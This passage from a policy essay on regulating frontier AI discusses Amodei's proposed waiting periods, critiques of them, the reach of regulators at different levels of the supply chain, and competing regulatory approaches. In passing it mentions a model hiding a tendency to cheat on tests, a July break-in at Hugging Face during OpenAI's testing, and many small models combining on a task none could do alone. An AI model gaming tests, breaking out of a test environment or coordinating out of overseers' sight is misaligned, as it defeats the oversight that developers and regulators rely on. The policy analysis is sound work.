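It is harder to say when internal use begins. A developer tests unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and staff may start using one informally. Lorica raises similar questions about proposals to ban AI that improves itself, such as whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. The model's permissions would be a better trigger for legal duties than a date. A developer could owe a risk assessment before first letting a model run code on a machine with any route to the internet or to the company's own systems. This rule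 would have covered the test in July, which a rule about "deployment" might have missed because OpenAI was only evaluating the models.

### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could catch up with what models can do (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he followed this with principles for a federal law (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development there, because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states get ahead and believes AI can be built safely.

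Several of his proposals would apply before release:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- The government could block training and internal use as well as releases, through a defined process.
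- After a company developed a significantly stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future ones.

Anthropic has begun working with evaluators from METR, a non-profit research group, on these terms. An evaluator with an employee's access can notice things that testing a finished model would not reveal, such as a warning that managers ignored or a safeguard that engineers switched off to save time. But this access only lets evaluators observe, which is why the proposed power to block internal use matters so much.

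The wait would give staff time to examine a new model before it could influence its successors. A hidden flaw, such as a tendency to cheat on tests, is more dangerous in a model that helps design the next model's training. Another version of this idea would require three to nine months of public use first. Lorica doubts that version because customers don't give the model access to research tools and so might never see the relevant problems. Amodei's version doesn't depend on public use, but the wait is useful only if someone tests the model in conditions like those inside the company.

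Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much each measure would slow progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

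These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. They also rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities. A developer could avoid a rule like Amodei's by making many improvements, each too small to trigger the longer wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait.

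Anthropic also postponed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland supports the assessments, the tests and the evaluators, but wants a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement, which is much more than Amodei proposes.

Others think Amodei's proposals would mainly help his own company. According to Axios, David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

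The strongest evidence for the accusation is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before.

The accusation fits the November plan less well. A wait before a new model can help build the next one most holds back the company with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. Amodei also wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect its business would be unlikely to ask for either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic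 of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points.

Fixed costs are a better reason for suspicion. A $5 million audit takes 1 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.01 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Lawmakers can deal with this by scaling duties to a developer's size, as California and the first FRONTIER Act did.

They should be more careful about who chooses and pays the evaluators. Lorica compares private testing firms with the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis while being paid by the banks that sold them. A regulator could avoid this conflict by assigning evaluators to each company and paying them from a levy on all large developers.

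## Which level regulators can reach

A regulator that appoints its own evaluators still has to decide whether to send them to the few companies that train models, the companies that host those models or the far larger number that use them. A regulator has reach only if it can find the responsible actor, bind that actor by law, check compliance and thereby change what happens. For example, a court could bind a thief who had stolen Alder's weights, but only after somebody had found the thief.

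Rules also have two drawbacks that vary a great deal between levels. A rule may stop harmless activity along with harmful activity, and officials may be unable to reverse a decision that wrongly blocked or allowed something.

### Six levels compared

The table assumes that the actor is in the regulator's own country.

| Level | Find the actor | Bind it | Check compliance | Change what happens | Harmless activity caught | Undo a mistake |
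|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private weights | Easy | Easy | Hard from outside | A great deal | Little, unless officials block training | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Hosted access | Easy | Easy | Fairly easy | A great deal, within hours | Potentially a lot | Mostly |
| Copy run by a customer | Fairly easy | Depends on the customer | Hard | One customer at a time | Little | Mostly |
| Published weights | The developer, easily; holders of copies, hardly ever | Only the developer, in practice | Whether the file is public, but not what copies do | A great deal before release, very little after | A lot, if officials ban publication | A ban, yes; a release, no |
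| Deployers | Usually possible | Easy | Possible, but there are too many | One business at a time | Little from a ban, more from paperwork | Often |
| Users | Hard | Easy once found | Only after the harm | One person at a time | Very little | The penalty, sometimes; the harm, often not |

Few companies hold private weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States, and a California law already binds the largest. Checking what these companies do is harder, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A rule at this level can have a large effect as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights. Requiring companies to guard their weights disrupts hardly anyone's work, whereas blocking training also stops useful research. Officials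 can relax a rule if it proves too strict, but they can't recover stolen weights.

Because Fable 5 was a hosted model, the Commerce Department needed only one letter to Anthropic in June to cut off access worldwide that same evening. The threat of prosecution was enough to make the company comply. The letter also stopped a huge amount of harmless use, since Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Access was restored after 18 days. Cutting off access to a hosted model can't take back attack code it has already written for someone. Hosted access also lets testers try out a filter much as a user would, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Fable 5, though passing a short test doesn't prove that a filter will hold.

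A developer knows which customers have copies and can give the regulator a list. An insurer has to obey the regulator, but the Pentagon is part of the same government and may have more influence than the regulator. The customer keeps the records, and Anthropic could not see even the risk scores for prompts to Claude Gov. If ordered to, a customer can switch off its copy, which affects only its own work, and switch it back on if the order was a mistake. But a customer that wrongly received a copy may promise to delete it and keep a backup.

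The fourth row of the table covers two cases, before and after a model is published. Before publication, regulators have to identify and regulate only one developer, but afterwards they would have to do the same for countless strangers. Nobody can check what every copy of Kimi K3 is doing, though anyone can confirm that Moonshot has published it. A ban on publication would work if the developer obeyed it, but it would deprive hospitals and researchers of local copies they need. Officials can't reverse a release, though they can lift a ban that turns out to be a mistake.

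Deployers have premises and customers, so authorities can usually find them, and a Canadian tribunal was easily able to issue a binding order against Air Canada. The EU will require employers to keep logs of high-risk systems, which inspectors can check, but inspectors could never visit every employer, and each order changes only one business. A plain ban on nudify tools burdens honest companies far less than a duty to document every tool. An airline can refund a fare, but a rejected job applicant may never seek a remedy because they may never learn that anything went wrong.

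Someone who makes fake nude pictures at home is very hard to detect until a picture spreads. The police can enforce criminal law once they identify that person, but by then the victim has suffered harm that a court can't undo, and a conviction stops only one offender. Enforcement doesn't affect lawful users, and a court can overturn a wrongful conviction.

### Few actors early, more information late

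The number of actors grows quickly further down the table. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace the business relationships of 36 large model providers, and finds a network of about 9,700 organisations. Cen and colleagues argue that a few companies at the top of this network hold most of the resources and control, while use and risk spread rapidly at the bottom. The count includes chipmakers and investors as well as businesses that use AI. It leaves out private deals, and its coverage is thinnest far from the large providers, so there are probably many more deployers than it shows.

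A regulator with 100 inspectors could station ten at each of ten developers all year. If it had to cover 9,700 organisations instead, each inspector would have 97 to visit, which would take nearly four years at two weeks per visit.

Ten inspectors at Alder's developer still could not tell whether the wholesaler's $18,000 was going to a real supplier or a fraudster, which the wholesaler could have found out with one telephone call. A rule for developers therefore usually has to allow or block an ability for large groups of users at once, without knowing what each person wants it for. Blocking the ability is worthwhile if

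h × H > (1 − h) × b

where h is the share of uses that are harmful, H the average damage from a harmful use and b the average benefit of a harmless one.

Suppose one use of an AI ability in 100,000 is harmful. If the ability is writing persuasive emails and a successful fraud costs $10,000, the expected damage is 10 cents per use. That is less than even a $1 benefit to an ordinary user, so pursuing the fraudsters makes more sense than blocking the ability. If the ability is designing viruses and the average damage is $1 billion, the expected damage is $10,000 per use, and blocking is worthwhile even if a typical researcher gains $1,000. Nobody knows the real numbers for rare disasters, and the comparison assumes that blocked users can't get the same help elsewhere.

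*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) divides private authority along similar lines. It gives model providers the stronger claim to decide which abilities to release, because they may see dangers that no customer could detect in time, and gives deployers the stronger claim to decide on particular actions within their own business. A provider's emergency veto over a catastrophic model doesn't entitle it to run its customers' ordinary approvals. Similarly, a government that can block a model that helps people make weapons doesn't need to approve how a wholesaler pays its invoices.

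### Models developed and hosted abroad

A single request can involve several countries, as when a clinic in Portugal uses a Canadian company's service that runs in an Irish data centre on American chips. Ansari draws on research that separates three kinds of national control over computing, which depend on where the machines are, where their operator is based and where the chip vendor is based. One country usually has all three when a company trains a model, but they are often split between countries when people use it. Related research contrasts a "Compute North", which can govern training, with a "Compute South", which can mostly govern only deployment. In much of the world, the government therefore has real leverage only over the use of a model.

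A government that faces a foreign model has several options:

- It can set conditions for access to its market. The EU's model rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. This works on companies that want European customers, but DeepSeek's owners simply answered that European law did not apply to them.
- It can act on the local companies that carry a service, as Malaysia did when it restricted Grok. Determined users can get around a national block with software that disguises their location.
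- It can regulate local deployers. An employer in Dublin has to answer to an Irish authority even if its hiring tool relies on a model from California.
- It can refuse to buy the model for its own offices.
- It can encourage local companies to host a published model, which puts the host within reach of its own courts.

None of these options lets a government change the weights of a foreign developer's model or keep a foreign service running. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Their governments could do nothing when the US government cut off the newest version. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, wrote that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that American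 rules could arbitrarily end projects in their countries.

Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, but this would have been a poor hedge because within two weeks OpenAI was also limiting its newest model at the US government's request. South Korea's state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models is more promising. A country could also run a published model on domestic machines, where a US government letter to the developer could not cut it off. This option would be available much sooner than a new national model, but the country would have to supply its own filters, monitoring and security staff.

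### Four views on where to aim the law

Supporters of regulating models by their capabilities want someone other than the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that developers have broken their own safety commitments, so the government should set mandatory standards and every frontier model should have to pass a test before the public can use it. Third Way, an American think tank, would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first. It also wants decisions to block a model to be time-limited and reversible wherever possible.

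Ball and Ramakrishnan question how the law would identify the models to test. California and New York use the amount of computation in training, but in 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming. Even counting the computation is difficult. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 7 × 10²⁵ calculations, but the run fails at 60 percent and restarts from the beginning. The total exceeds California's threshold only if the failed attempt counts, which brings it to 1.12 × 10²⁶. A law could instead apply only to models with proven dangerous abilities, but then companies would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Mandatory tests would reduce that incentive.

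The case for regulating models would look much weaker if people regularly used extra tools or computing time to get dangerous abilities out of models that had passed their tests. Google's Big Sleep is an early sign that this is possible, though Google built it to help defenders find software flaws.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare such developers to banks. A change of management doesn't make a drug riskier, but bad management can quickly make a bank's safe product dangerous. Similarly, many risks at an AI company lie outside any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the monitoring software, or hundreds of small models might work together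 on something that none could do alone.

Under this approach, a developer might have to report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities in its systems. Officials would not need to decide whether an update counts as a new model. A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already know how to treat related companies as one. The paper leaves the strictness of the rules open, from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

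In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written while Fable 5 was offline, Ball also argued that if models eventually keep learning after release, their weights may change every day and differ between users, which would make "the model" a hopeless legal category. He proposed that the government license private auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. He acknowledged that those plans would be a weak standard at first, but he expected the auditors to learn what a better one should contain.

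The greatest threat to this approach is that dangerous abilities may become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which computing power has diminishing returns, so the biggest developers' advantage shrinks over time. If that happened, a $1 billion threshold would exempt many companies whose models could do serious harm. DeepSeek's estimate that it is three to six months behind the leaders is weaker evidence, because a company can be slightly behind and still spend heavily.

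People who prefer to regulate use start with how harm occurs. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harm arises from the way a model combines with people, institutions and other technology. It compares this to Hurricane Katrina, where weak public services also contributed to the deaths, but the authorities afterwards spent $14.5 billion on flood control. The essay proposes that deployers assess each use, with help from outside experts and the people affected, and leaves the larger systemic risks to others. It accepts changes to a model when they are the best way to prevent a harm, and cites the success of filtering training data.

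Regulating deployment takes context into account, which is a strength, but the rules can become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas bill HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on employment. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. That is an extreme reading of the bill, but a cautious lawyer might well have followed it.

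If a model caused a serious disaster before anyone deployed it, that would show the limits of this approach. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, was a minor case, and there was no deployer who could have assessed the risk.

Goemans and colleagues would spread duties more widely, while keeping the rules for models:

| Target | Possible duties | Difficulty |
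|---|---|---|
| Systems | Companies whose products greatly extend a model's abilities test them and add safeguards | Picking these companies out from a vast number of others |
| Companies | Reporting channels, safety committees, perhaps registration | Little effect on published models; may favour established firms or turn into box-ticking |
| Agents | Limits on access, unique identifiers, rules for communication between agents | Tests of a single model don't reveal how agents behave together |
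| Cloud providers | Identity checks, searches for dangerous content or unusual computing patterns | Privacy law, cost, and misuse that looks like ordinary work |

They also want society to strengthen its defences, for instance by screening DNA orders, because some misuse will get past every other measure.

Goemans and colleagues suggest combining weak signals in the cloud. For example, a classifier might flag a customer's activity as possibly dangerous just as the customer's computing use jumps. Neither signal alone would justify reading the customer's records, but the two together might, unless the activity matched a verified customer's known work. Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous work will always use enough computing power to stand out, and say nobody has yet studied the legal and commercial obstacles in depth.

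A major accident would badly damage the case for spreading duties if investigators found that the developer, the company that built the agent and the cloud provider had each obeyed the law but expected another to stop the danger. This is a realistic worry because, as Reed and colleagues point out, no single actor in the supply chain has a complete picture of the system. A law could reduce the risk by naming one company that has to act when the others report a problem.

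These views are more compatible than they seem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some rules on models and uses, and Goemans and colleagues treat rules for companies as a foundation for the other rules. A regulator with few experts should probably begin with the largest developers, where ten inspectors can learn a lot, and rely on existing law to address fraud and abuse. Duties for cloud providers can follow once someone has shown that such duties work.

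### Is hosted access really the easiest to reach?

Hosted access does best on the four parts of reach, and the June order is the clearest evidence. That advantage depends on users staying with the provider that received the order, but many have already moved away from American models. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-July 2026, Chinese models were processing 58 percent of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter.

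The order against Fable 5 can't explain most of that change. Gordon's article shows that the four most popular models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week of the order. Price is a more likely reason, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50. Still, the shutdown gave businesses another reason to switch, and Z.ai advertised its new model as one that no government could suddenly withdraw.

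When OpenRouter's customers leave Fable 5 for a published model, they move to a different host, which still runs the model for them and which a regulator may be able to reach. But one letter is no longer enough to cut off access, because any company with the right hardware can offer the same file. If one host closes the service, customers can go to another, perhaps in a country that won't cooperate.

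Controls on hosted services also work best against the least capable users, who pose the least danger. Ansari rated 13 of 20 such mechanisms adequate against a user with few skills and resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against the most capable. Hosted access is therefore easiest to regulate while a new ability exists only in closed models. That period may last about half a year, after which a determined attacker can use a published model instead.

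A regulator that depends on this reach may also want to preserve it, which means keeping the strongest models under a few companies' control. The Knight essay warns that a focus on models lets a small group of rich companies shape what regulators accept as compliance. Ball fears that if only a small group can use the best AI, it will be people and institutions that are already powerful, including the federal government. He was about to join OpenAI, which profits from wide release, but that doesn't determine whether his concern is valid.

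This objection is much stronger against some measures than others. A filter that treats all customers alike restricts what they can do with a model without favouring any of them. The list of organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June gave the listed companies an advantage, because they could use the model to find flaws in their software while their competitors could not. A government that limits access to selected users should publish its criteria and let small companies and independent researchers apply.

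A government could also abuse the power to switch off a model, using it to punish a company that criticised it, help a favoured competitor or put pressure on another country. Greenberg Traurig described the June order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security, so there was no precedent to limit it. Ball wrote at the time that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

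*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of the same danger with controls built into chips, which a government could use to watch legitimate research or deny computing power to political opponents. It accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, but argues that no single government, company or regulator should control enforcement. It proposes giving civil society groups access to the audit records and the right to challenge decisions before an independent body.

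For hosted models, requiring officials to justify each emergency suspension promptly to a judge would serve the same purpose. A judge might sometimes end a justified suspension, but officials who then found better evidence could suspend the model again the same day.
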